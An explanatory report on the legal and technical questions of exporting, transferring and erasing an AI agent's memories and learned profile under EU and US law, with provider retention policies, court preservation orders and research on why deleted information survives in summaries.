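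The division is hard to apply to an agent's memory. If the seller's 310 entries split like the ChatGPT entries that Dash and colleagues examined, about 239 would repeat or paraphrase her own words, and the other 71 would be the provider's conclusions. The entries aren't labeled, so a provider that wanted to withhold the 71 would first have to identify them. The 40 unstated preferences are inferences by definition, so she probably can't demand them under Article 20.

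Article 15, the right of access, is wider. It entitles her to a copy of all the personal data the company holds about her, whoever produced it. That includes opinions, as the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam, asked to see his marked script. The court ruled that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, because information, whether objective or subjective, is personal data if it relates to a person through its content, purpose or effect. "Prefers a quick sale to the best price" assesses the seller much as an examiner's comment assesses a candidate, and it affects how the agent treats her.

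A provider could answer with *YS and Others* (2014), in which the same court held that a case officer's analysis of how the law applied to residence permit applicants was not their personal data, although the facts about them in it were. By analogy, the seller may be entitled to the conclusion about quick sales but not to the instructions and scoring rules that produced it. Article 15 also protects the rights of others, including trade secrets, but a company can't use that protection to refuse everything.

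So she can probably read her 40 preferences but can't insist on having them in a form built for transfer. That matters less than it once did, because, as *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* points out, language-model agents can work with data in mixed formats without a shared schema. If the old provider sends her a plain document listing the 40 preferences, a new assistant can read it. She mostly loses direct transfer, which companies seldom offer anyway. In *A turning point for AI portability* (March 2026), the Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that works on moving data between services, calls direct transfer a work in progress with few exceptions and doubts that technical difficulty is the reason.

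The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, goes beyond Article 20 in places. A company the European Commission has named a gatekeeper must give users free, continuous and real-time access to data they provided or generated through their activity on the listed service. It is debatable whether a company's conclusion about a user counts as data generated by her "activity". The act applies service by service and can cover virtual assistants. In March 2026, the Data Transfer Initiative reported that the Open Markets Institute and others had asked the Commission to designate virtual assistants and chatbots.

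ChatGPT's designation on August 31, 2026 came under a different law, the Digital Services Act. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the resulting duties as risk assessment, mitigation, audits, data access and transparency reports. The data access is for researchers, so a departing user can't use it to get their records. Draft guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR fit together do address portability, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *109th Plenary meeting* (2025). In March, the European Commission (2026) expected to adopt the final text in the last quarter of the year.

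The United States has no general federal equivalent, but some states give people access rights. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the state's privacy law entitles people to see the inferences a business has drawn about them, but lets the business protect the trade secrets behind those inferences. The European cases lead to a similar result.

### The claim to the learned profile

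The seller argues that she should be able to take the whole profile because it is about her and the provider built it from her messages in order to serve her. If she has to leave it behind, she must either spend months teaching a new assistant the same things or stay with her current provider. Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) argue that portability law still favors the companies that hold data over the people the data describes, and they want lawmakers to recognize data as fundamental to a person's identity.

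The provider can object that its analysis cost money, that a rival would get the result for free, and that the profile might reveal how its system works. A competitor with thousands of conversations and matching profiles could indeed learn a good deal about the method that connects them. But one user's list of plain sentences reveals little, and the seller doesn't need the method. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the EU court faced a similar conflict. It ruled that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure actually applied, and left disputes over trade secrets to a regulator or court. A comparable rule would suit profiles, giving the user the conclusions and letting the provider keep its method secret unless someone shows a need to examine it.

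The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* takes roughly this position. Its principles exclude training data and model weights "not specifically related to the user" but include personal data that a service uses to customize what it does. Under that wording, the 40 preferences should be portable. The adapter is a harder case because it consists of weights, but they relate specifically to the seller. She would gain little from the file, though, because it works only with the model the provider trained it for.

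A rule that covers only readable profiles gives a provider a reason to keep its conclusions about a user in forms like the adapter, which nobody can read or hand over. Regulators would have to ask what a system does with information about a user, as well as which sentences it stores.

### What the assistants export and import

Article 20 requires the old provider to release a user's data, but it doesn't require the new provider to accept it. Competition has done more to get new providers to accept data. Anthropic and Google, which had an obvious interest in winning over ChatGPT's users, both launched import tools in March 2026.

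The user pastes a prompt from Anthropic into the old assistant and copies the answer into Claude. Claude extracts what it considers key information and stores it as separate memory entries. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes the feature as experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. That seems inconsistent with Anthropic's newer description of Claude's memory as including the people and places in a user's life.

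Google offers the same copy-and-paste method and also imports whole chat histories (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* lists the limits: five ZIP files a day, up to 5 GB each, from personal accounts only. Google saves the imported chats in the user's activity and uses that data to improve its services, including by training AI models. The tool is not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, so it excludes the people with the strongest legal right to export their data. Google was still promoting the tool in November 2026 (*ICYMI*, 2026).

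*How to Divorce Your Chatbot*, in the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion (2026), reports that Meta accepts chat files from other services too. OpenAI's instructions for university accounts suggest uploading an old conversation file to a new ChatGPT chat, but ChatGPT can then refer to the file only in that chat.

| Assistant | What a user can take out | What a user can bring in |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ZIP file of chats and other account data, with a viewer | An old chat file, for reference in one conversation |
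| Claude | Chats and all memory entries | Pasted text, which Claude turns into memory entries |
| Gemini | Chats, through Google's general download service, Takeout | Pasted text and ZIP files of chats, outside Europe |
| Meta AI | Account information in HTML or JSON, as Meta describes | Chat files |

### What a summary loses

In a carefully written prompt, Anthropic asks the old assistant to list every memory with its date and to keep the user's own words where possible. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not summarize, group, or omit any entries" and ends by asking whether the list is complete. But the old assistant may have only part of the memory store in its input when it answers, so its confirmation is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

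For example, the memory entry made from the seller's remark in March had already left out the condition about June. When she asks for an export, the old assistant might write only that she is selling a house and is open to offers. Claude would then extract the key points from that sentence, and might discard it as unrelated to work. The new assistant has no way to tell that her original remark included a condition or a figure.

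Goyal and Ray (2026) measured this kind of loss in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* They wrote 48 artificial histories, each with 160 questions whose answers were random codes, so that a model couldn't know them from training. One model condensed a history into notes, and another answered the questions from those notes. The second model's accuracy was either 9.9 percentage points higher or 13.3 points lower than with its own notes, depending on which model had written the notes it was given. In an earlier check, one model's notes had kept 86% of the necessary evidence and the other's 65%, which probably explains much of the difference.

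A store in which both models recorded facts in a fixed structure of subject, relation and value lost almost nothing when it passed from one model to the other. With notes, about 80% of the shortfall in accuracy came from information that the model that wrote them had left out at the start. Rewriting the notes without the original history did not restore 90% of the new model's normal performance in any of 48 cases. With the history, repair succeeded in 34 of 48 cases for transfers in one direction.

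Both models were small, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and scripted facts are simpler than a person's life. The loss from inheriting notes, averaged over both directions, also did not clear the five-point threshold that Goyal and Ray had set in advance. Today's leading models surely write better notes. But no model can recover a fact that is missing from everything it receives, so the seller should take her conversations as well as any summary of them.

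Moving the memory store itself would avoid the need for a summary. *MIGRO* (2026) reports carrying one memory from a small Qwen model to two larger models from other families, without rebuilding it from the full history. With every model tested, the transferred memory gave better answers than a keyword search, a window of recent history or no memory. But those models all used the same memory system, and commercial assistants do not. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude share no schema for memory. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to other software, covers how to send such records but not how to interpret them.

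### Risks in the file

The seller's archive also contains information about other people, which may include her sister's divorce, her broker's private opinion of the buyer, and a friend's medical results. Under Articles 15 and 20, her rights must not harm those of others. The 2017 guidelines let a person move such data for personal use but bar the new company from using it for its own purposes, such as marketing to her contacts. That restriction is hard to reconcile with an import tool that adds the archive to the provider's training data by default, and the sister will never know that her information was moved.

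Someone else may request the file by pretending to be her. In 2019 James Pavur posed as Casey Knerr, with her consent, and requested her data from companies. About a quarter of those that held any data sent it without checking who was asking. A chatbot archive would be much more valuable to an impostor than most of what they sent. The import prompts offer a quicker way to get this information, since anyone at her unlocked laptop can paste one in and get a list of what the assistant has stored about her. Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) therefore asks companies to authenticate both the user and the other service before any direct transfer.

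Once the seller has the file, she is responsible for keeping it safe. Tech and Social Cohesion writes mainly about people in conflict zones, for whom a readable archive on a phone could be dangerous at a checkpoint. The seller faces smaller risks, such as a shared computer or a hacked cloud drive, but the file still puts two years of her life in one searchable place. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, criticizes the EU's draft guidelines for treating the risks of portability less seriously than other data-protection risks. That criticism is fair, but it is a better argument for safer exports than for fewer exports, because a person who can't export her records has to trust the provider's account of what they contain.

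### Choosing what to move

Most exports don't let users choose what to include. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties group, built an open-source tool called Selective Memory that does. It runs on the user's own computer and uses keywords and simple patterns to flag conversations in a ChatGPT or Claude export that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user decides which conversations to keep and what to black out, and the tool produces an edited file for the new service.

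CDT presents it as a demonstration meant to prompt the AI companies to act, and it has clear limits. Users have to install Python and review conversations one at a time, which would take the seller 20 hours for her 2,400 conversations at half a minute each. Keyword rules would probably catch "$400,000" but miss a message saying that she can't face another month of viewings, which is nearly as useful to a buyer. Tech and Social Cohesion also points out that the categories that matter in one place may be wrong for another, where the dangerous fact could be a person's religion or attendance at a protest.

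The Data Transfer Initiative is working on how companies transfer user data to one another. Besides the rule on customization, its five principles call for downloads and direct transfers in a documented format, open technical standards that work in both directions, no unduly restrictive terms, and security checks on whoever receives the data. It has written a common format for conversation histories and is testing a registry of recipients it has vetted. *Portable Memory*, a format proposed by the software company MacPaw, covers the memories themselves. It stores them as plain files that the user can open in a text editor, and it requires the receiving software to preserve any field it doesn't recognize. A service with no field for "only if nothing better turns up by June" would still have to keep those words with the record.

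Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* proposes the Human Context Protocol, which would change where an agent's memory is kept. The user would control a layer of personal context that moves between tools, and she could share it selectively by role, consent and purpose. An agent planning her move could then see her dates but not the lowest price she would accept. Leaving a provider would mostly mean withdrawing its permission to read this context. This is the most attractive of the proposals for a former user, but it can't make a provider forget what its agent has already read. An agent negotiating the sale would also need her lowest price, which is the figure she most wants to protect.

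For now the seller has to do the sorting by hand. She needs a complete archive for herself and a much smaller file for the new assistant.

| Record | Her own archive | The new assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Takes all 2,400, on an encrypted drive | Gets a selection, without the sister's divorce or the lowest price |
| Memory entries | Takes all 310 | Gets those that are still true, in her corrected wording |
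| Learned profile | Requests all 40 preferences under the right of access | Gets the ones she agrees with, but not "prefers a quick sale" |
| Action logs | Takes them as evidence | Gets nothing |
| Access keys | Revokes them and keeps none | Gets new ones, for fewer than nine accounts if possible |
| Search index | Leaves it | Builds its own |
| Adapter | Leaves it | Can't use it |

The $400,000 figure is the one item she may be tempted to bring along, since the new assistant could use it in handling offers. If she does, two companies will hold it instead of one, and the buyer might be a customer of the second as well. She could instead type it in when an offer arrives, in a chat that creates no memories. Before she asks the old provider to erase anything, she should open her export and check that it includes the conversation from March.

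## What must be erased and what may be kept

Once the seller has the March conversation in her export, she can ask the provider to erase its own copies. If the GDPR covers her, Article 17 gives her a right to erasure, subject to conditions and exceptions. The provider therefore has to work out item by item what it must erase and what it may keep.

### Making the request

The seller needs at least one of six grounds, which the European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) summarizes. The Board is the joint body of regulators that replaced the Article 29 Working Party. The grounds are:

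- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected it.
- She withdraws her consent, and the company has no other legal basis for using the data.
- She successfully objects to the use, or she objects to direct marketing.
- The company used the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires the company to erase it.
- The company collected the data from a child through an online service, on the basis of consent.

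The first ground fits her best. The provider collected her data to run an agent for her, and it no longer runs one. The law firm CMS says this ground applies, for example, when a contract has been fulfilled, unless the company has a separate duty to keep the records. A user who stayed and wanted the agent to forget only the $400,000 would have a weaker case, because the provider could reply that the agent still needs the figure to advise her.

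Article 17 covers the 40 inferred preferences as well as her messages because, unlike the right to portability, it is not limited to data she provided.

Next the provider checks five exceptions. It may keep data that it needs for freedom of expression, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for archiving or research in the public interest, or for legal claims. Only legal obligations and legal claims are likely to matter for a consumer agent. Each exception applies only as far as keeping the data is necessary, so tax law may justify keeping the seller's invoices but not her conversations. If a provider claimed that improving its models was scientific research, it would still have to show that erasing her data would seriously impair that research, which is unlikely when hers is one account among millions.

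Fraud prevention is not among the exceptions. A provider that wants to keep security logs has to argue that it still needs them for their original purpose, so her ground for erasure doesn't apply to them. That argument is reasonable for a record of sign-ins but poor for two years of chat.

The provider must erase the data "without undue delay" and tell the former user within one month what it has done. It can take up to two more months over a difficult request if it explains the delay to her within the first month. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell her that she can complain to a regulator or go to court.

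Under Article 19, it must also notify everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If she asks, it must tell her who they are. She should ask, since her agent may have passed details to recipients she has never heard of, such as a moving company's booking agent. The notice doesn't guarantee deletion, because a recipient with its own reason to hold the data decides for itself whether to delete it.

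### Employers, home computers and shared agents

All of this assumes that the provider is the controller (the party that decides why and how to use the data), as it normally is for a consumer subscription.

Suppose instead that the seller's employer had paid for the agent and she had used it at work. The employer would ordinarily be the controller and the provider its processor, handling the data on the employer's instructions. She would send her request to the employer, and the provider would have to help the employer carry it out. According to OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account*, members of business and university workspaces can't delete their own accounts and have to contact their organization.

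When the provider's service to the employer ends, Article 28(3)(g) says the contract must require the provider to delete or return all the personal data, whichever the employer chooses, and to delete remaining copies unless EU or national law requires it to store them. An employee's departure doesn't trigger this duty, so a departing employee has to rely on Article 17. Her employer can probably keep the contracts that the agent drafted, because it still needs them, but it has much less reason to keep a note in her profile that she gets nervous before board meetings.

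A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. If the provider trained its models on the employer's data without being instructed to, the employee could send a request directly to the provider.

Some people run an agent at home, with a freely available model and memory files on their own computer. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, so nobody has to erase those files for the user, who can delete them herself. Any company she connects to the agent still has duties for the data it holds.

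The GDPR's household exemption works badly for someone who used another person's agent. If a couple shared an agent on his computer and then separated, he might still have two years of her conversations. As long as he kept them private, she would probably have no GDPR claim against him, although other privacy law might help. If he published them or used them in his business, he would lose the exemption.

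The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, though EU countries may make their own rules. OpenAI accepts requests from other people to delete a dead user's account, even if they don't have access to the user's email.

### Why closing the account may not be enough

Closing an account ends a contract, while an erasure request invokes a legal right and starts a one-month deadline. Some companies confuse the two. The European Data Protection Board describes controllers that let people delete a profile or an app but kept the account and other data in their internal systems, believing they had complied.

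When a user deletes a ChatGPT account, OpenAI deletes the data within 30 days but may keep a limited set for longer "where required or permitted by law." "Permitted" could cover a lot in the United States, where the law lets companies keep most data. Deleting the account doesn't cancel a subscription billed through Apple, and if the same email address runs an advertising account, a campaign may keep adding charges.

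The seller should make a written request and wait for the provider's answer before closing the account, since closing it first may make it harder to prove that the data is hers. The request should name the conversations, memory entries, profile, search index, logs and adapter, because a provider may take "my data" to mean only what appears on her screen.

### What European regulators found

The Board's findings come from a coordinated investigation in 2025, in which 32 regulators took part and 764 organizations answered their questionnaire. Almost two-thirds of the regulators rated compliance as "average." More than half of the respondents were public bodies, and most had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so the rating is weak evidence about large AI providers, which handle many requests. The technical mistakes the investigation found are more useful, because an agent's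 provider could easily make the same ones.

Half of the regulators raised concerns about backups. Many organizations excluded them from erasure without giving a reason, or waited for newer copies to overwrite the old ones. The Board accepts that editing a backup can be unwise, because the organization may need an intact copy after a ransomware attack. In that case, the organization should record erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the backup. This requires keeping some data about people who asked for erasure, but an account number and a date are enough.

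Some organizations anonymized data instead of deleting it, and several regulators found the anonymization inadequate. The organizations had masked part of a record or replaced a name with a code, which does not count as erasure. A provider could easily make the same mistake with conversations. If it took the seller's name out of the March chat, anyone who saw the street address and the $460,000 asking price could still work out who wrote it.

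More than a dozen regulators reported trouble with the exceptions, which some organizations applied without looking at the particular request. One organization thought that the right didn't cover personal data in emails at all. That interpretation would exclude a great deal of the data held by an agent that has spent two years reading someone's inbox.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would keep the basic structure of Article 17 but change some related rules. Information would not count as personal data for a company with no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another company could identify them. A provider might then claim that the law does not cover chats without names, although the address in the seller's chat should defeat that claim. Companies could also more easily refuse access requests made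 for purposes other than data protection, which could hurt a former user who wants the logs to prove a leak. Until the European Parliament and the Council both adopt a text, the existing articles govern her request.

### Deletion rights in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to deletion. Around 20 states have broad privacy laws, and most of these include such a right, but the wording varies in ways that affect a learned profile. Virginia's right covers data the consumer provided and data the company obtained about them, while Utah's covers only data the consumer provided.

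*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) points out that California's law expressly treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, so the seller could demand to see the 40 preferences. But the right to delete covers information that a business has collected *from* the consumer, and the provider produced the preferences itself. On a strict reading, it would have to delete the March message but could keep "Prefers a quick sale to the best price." This would be a poor result, since the provider could only have drawn that conclusion from messages it has to delete. A court might avoid it by reading "collected" broadly, but the legislature could settle the matter with a short amendment.

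A business in California has 45 days to comply with a deletion request and can extend that once by another 45. California's exceptions are also wider than Europe's. One allows internal uses that fit what the consumer would expect from her relationship with the business, but a former user can fairly argue that she expects no further use of her data.

The July text of Representative Valerie Foushee's *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a US House bill, would give users nationwide the right to have a chatbot provider delete their chat logs or personal data on request. It would also bar providers from keeping chat logs for more than five years, unless the act or another law required it. Injured users could sue for their actual losses or up to $10,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would give users neither the right to deletion nor the right to sue.

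The deletion clause is probably too short. It has no deadline and no exceptions for fraud or legal claims, so a user who had cheated someone through an agent could ask the provider to destroy the evidence. A provider could also argue that the words "chat log or personal data" let it delete one and keep the other, though Foushee surely meant both. Like Warner's bill, this one will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

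### How long the providers keep data

A deleted ChatGPT conversation disappears from the user's account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to the company's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI may keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already "de-identified" the chat and separated it from the account. A clause in OpenAI's privacy policy, reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, connects the de-identification exception to users who let the company use their content to improve its models. If the seller left that permission on, a copy of the March conversation may survive without her name on it.

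Files may need to be deleted separately. If she uploaded her mortgage papers to a chat and ChatGPT saved them to her Library, deleting the chat doesn't delete them. Temporary chats, which never appear in her history, may stay on OpenAI's systems for up to 30 days.

A saved memory in ChatGPT can remain indefinitely after the user deletes the conversation it came from, because the user has to delete the memory separately. OpenAI has published no deadline for updating the newer memory summary after a user deletes a chat, and warns only that updates can take time.

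Anthropic announced in August 2025 that if users allow training on their data, it would keep that data for up to five years but exclude deleted chats from future training. ConductAtlas quotes a clause under which Google keeps some data, such as how often a person uses Gemini, until that person deletes their whole Google account, which few people will do just to leave an assistant.

| Assistant | Deleted conversation | Memory made from it | What may stay longer |
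|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Off OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Saved memory stays until the user deletes it, and a log for up to 30 days more | De-identified chats, and data needed for security or legal reasons |
| Claude | Off Anthropic's systems within 30 days | Stays until the user deletes it; the older design removed it within 24 hours | Data from users who allow training, for up to five years |
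| Gemini | Leaves the user's activity; chats the user doesn't delete go after 18 months by default | Gemini may find the fact again in another chat or connected app | Chats that reviewers have read, for up to three years; some usage data until the Google account closes |

### The order to keep deleted chats

In 2025, a lawsuit to which OpenAI's users were not parties overrode the company's 30-day deletion promise. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) traces the dispute to late 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles. Other publishers joined the suit. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which might show the system reproducing their work, and objected that OpenAI was deleting some of the logs.

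Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, recounts that she first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. At a hearing on January 22, 2025, she asked whether the company could instead set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that its users and many privacy laws called for deletion. By May, it still had not said whether it would preserve those chats without an order. On May 13, Wang therefore ordered OpenAI to keep and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

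According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected people on ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most businesses that used OpenAI's models through its developer interface (API). It didn't affect Enterprise or Edu customers. API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were also unaffected, because OpenAI had never stored their chats. As with confidentiality, large customers had negotiated a protection that ordinary users lacked.

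OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she declined. On June 26, District Judge Sidney Stein also left the order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he reasoned the court could infer that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. No doubt a few do, but people also delete chats about their illnesses, their marriages and the lowest price they would take for a house, and OpenAI had to keep those too.

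The order conflicted with Europeans' rights under Article 17. The exception for legal obligations covers only EU law and the law of member states, so an American court order doesn't qualify. OpenAI might have relied on the exception for legal claims, but it would have struggled to show that keeping every chat that Europeans had deleted was necessary for a copyright case in New York.

OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data lasted 136 days. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated October 9, ended it as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed web domains, most of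 them news sites, wherever the users were.

So a copy of a chat that an American deleted in June 2025 may still be in that store. OpenAI says the store holds limited user data from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team can access it. The data presumably starts in April because chats deleted that month were still within their 30-day deletion window when the order arrived. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would not give the data to the Times or the court "at this time."

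The publishers have since obtained other logs. On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized conversations, finding that Wang had properly weighed users' privacy, as MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports. The publishers then asked OpenAI to retrieve what could be millions of deleted chats, according to Belanger's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, and put off a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

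On July 9, the publishers asked for sanctions again. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its data for their work. OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false," according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. Users have made the opposite complaint, that OpenAI kept chats they had deleted.

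*New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by the law firm Duane Morris, advises companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. A provider that can do this has a better chance of persuading a judge to accept a narrow order. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data in the first place. This is a strong argument against keeping a user's conversations after she leaves, though it is a little unfair to a service whose users want it to remember things.

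### Keeping proof without keeping the secret

The seller may need the provider to keep some records. Suppose that three months after she leaves, the buyer's broker lets slip that an AI agent had advised a bid of $400,000. If the provider has erased every log, neither she nor the provider can show whether the figure came from her account. The provider also has a fair reason to keep proof that she authorized the $900 van.

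These are good reasons to keep a record of what the agent did, but they don't justify keeping everything she told it. Almost any customer might sue one day, so if that possibility were enough, the exception for legal claims would cancel the right to erasure. A provider should have to point to an actual dispute before it keeps the contents of conversations. Otherwise, it could keep only a log of each action's time and type, the service involved and the permission the agent relied on. The entry for the van would show that the agent sent the moving company a confirmation and that the seller had authorized bookings, but it would not include the message itself.

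A bare log can't settle a dispute about wording. The provider could instead give the seller the complete log as a file and keep only a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Before computing the hash, the provider should add a long random number to the file, give her the number and delete its own copy. Otherwise, someone who had the rest of an entry could try each likely price until the codes matched. There are only 161 round thousands from $300,000 to $460,000, so a computer could try them all almost instantly. If she later sued, she would produce the file and the number, and the provider could check that she hadn't changed anything.

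However, she could lose the file, or keep quiet about it if it would help the provider's case. A provider that already expects a dispute with her will therefore want its own copy, and the exception for legal claims probably allows one. The provider should keep that copy inaccessible to the agent and to staff who don't work on the dispute.

Under Article 18, the seller can also have a company store her data without otherwise using it if the company no longer needs the data but she needs it for a legal claim. If she suspects a leak, she should ask the provider to restrict the action logs in this way while it erases the rest, because neither of them can consult the logs once they are erased.

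### A schedule for the home seller

Thirty days is a reasonable time to delete an account, but the buyer may bid on the house next week. The provider should therefore stop its agents from reading any of her records on the day she asks, even if deletion takes the full month.

The schedule below assumes that the GDPR applies, that the former user has checked her export, and that nobody has started a lawsuit. The law doesn't set most of these periods. The extra 30 days for backups match what OpenAI allows for backups of deleted Library files in business workspaces, and they seem long enough for an ordinary provider.

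| Item | What the provider should do | By when | What it may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access keys for nine accounts | Revoke them, then delete its copies | The same day | The date on which it revoked each one |
| 2,400 conversations | Delete them, including copies that lack only her name | 30 days | Nothing |
| 310 memory entries | Delete them, including those whose conversations are already gone | 30 days | Nothing |
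| 40 inferred preferences and the summary | Delete them with the messages behind them | 30 days | Nothing |
| Search index | Delete every entry made from her records | 30 days | Nothing |
| Adapter | Delete the file | 30 days | Nothing |
| Action logs | Give her the full version and remove the contents from its own | 30 days | Times, actions and permissions, until the deadline for legal claims passes |
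| Sign-in and security logs | Delete them when they no longer help to detect misuse | A fixed date that it tells her | Nothing after that date |
| Invoices | Store them apart from the agent's data | At once | The invoices, for as long as tax law requires |
| Backups | Let them expire, and repeat the deletions if it restores one | 60 days | Nothing |
| Her erasure request | Record that it complied | When it replies to her | Her account number, the date and the outcome, but not the $400,000 |

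## Deleting an agent's stored memories and testing the result

Making an agent forget only the $400,000 figure is harder than emptying the seller's account, because few memory systems record which items came from her March remark. When a user leaves, copies outside her account, such as an answer that another agent saved, can also be hard to find because they may not carry her account number.

### Why copies survive

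Derived memory survives because deleting a conversation doesn't make the provider's software update the summary or the learned profile. Some systems also link related notes and revise the older ones when a new one arrives, so a note about moving dates may now include the price. Ding and colleagues describe this kind of deletion as an edit to what the agent retrieves rather than an erasure. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that copies of an item can also remain in audit records and in stores that several agents share.

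*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples of failed deletion from three commercial assistants. ChatGPT mentioned a fact right after the user had asked it to forget that fact. In Copilot, the user also removed the fact from the saved memories, but it came back because the old chat still contained it. Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but its earlier replies still revealed the information. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often deletion fails.

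Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how often deleted information survives in a summary. They planted random codes in 50 long chat histories, had a model condense each history into key facts, and compared several ways of deleting the codes. When they deleted only the original text, one of the two models tested still revealed the code in 21% of cases, the same rate as with no deletion, and the other revealed it in 22%. The rates were this low largely because the summaries had already dropped most of the codes. A summary is more likely to keep a house price than a meaningless code, so the seller's figure would probably survive more often.

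Recovery fell to zero when Chen and colleagues also rewrote the summary from the cleaned text, emptied it, or replaced the code with a redaction mark. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), reports that 11% and 10% of codes in the same audit were still recoverable after rewriting, though it may have used a different version of Chen and colleagues' paper. Whichever figures are right, a provider that rewrites a summary should check that the new one omits the deleted fact.

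After a deletion, searching an agent's memory for a secret's exact wording can miss information that lets a model reconstruct it. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) stored the three parts of a code in separate records, along with the rule for joining them. The complete code appeared nowhere in memory, but three small models rebuilt it exactly in 62% to 99% of cases.

### Deletion that follows provenance

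Provenance is a record of what something was made from. Each time the software creates an item, it can save the identifiers of the earlier items it used. These links form a graph, which the software can follow from a deleted record to everything made from it.

Ohrimenko built a system called DeLLM that does this for conversations. It treats a reply as dependent on every message that was in the model's input when the model wrote the reply. If Dep(*m*) is the set of messages to delete along with message *m*, then

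Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′) for every reply *m*′ that had *m* in its input.

In her example, a user says in message 1 that they live in Paris. The model had that message in its input when it wrote replies 2, 4 and 8, so deleting message 1 removes those replies too. Replies 4 and 8 would otherwise let a reader work out where the user lives.

The rule is strict because it deletes a reply even if the deleted message was in the input but didn't affect the reply. Most assistants include the previous exchange in the input for the next reply, so each reply depends on the one before, and deleting an early message would also delete the rest of the conversation. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model only the stored messages most relevant to the question, five in its experiments.

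Ohrimenko tested the system on 100 invented people. After a deletion, it answered 2.5% of questions about the deleted facts correctly, compared with 1% to 1.7% for the same models with no memory, which could only guess. It still answered every question about the other facts. Models given the whole conversation and told to forget certain facts still answered at least 96% of questions about them.

For 20 of the people, she also tried deleting every message with a similar meaning. To remove as much as DeLLM did, she had to set the similarity threshold so low that correct answers about unrelated facts fell from 100% to about 26%.

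A summary may draw on hundreds of messages, so deleting it whenever one of them is deleted would be wasteful. DeLLM doesn't yet handle summaries, but Ohrimenko proposes rebuilding them from the remaining sources. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reference counts to delete items that depend only on the deleted record and keep those with other support. But a summary with 50 other sources can still contain the $400,000, so the provider also has to rebuild it.

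A workable procedure combines the two designs:

1. Block the record and everything reachable from it, so that no agent can read them while the work continues.
2. Delete items that have no other source.
3. Rebuild items with several sources from the sources that remain.
4. Remove the old index entries, and clear caches and unfinished plans.
5. Repeat the deletion whenever the provider restores a backup.

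Blocking comes first because a background process could otherwise read the old memory entry and put the figure into a new summary.

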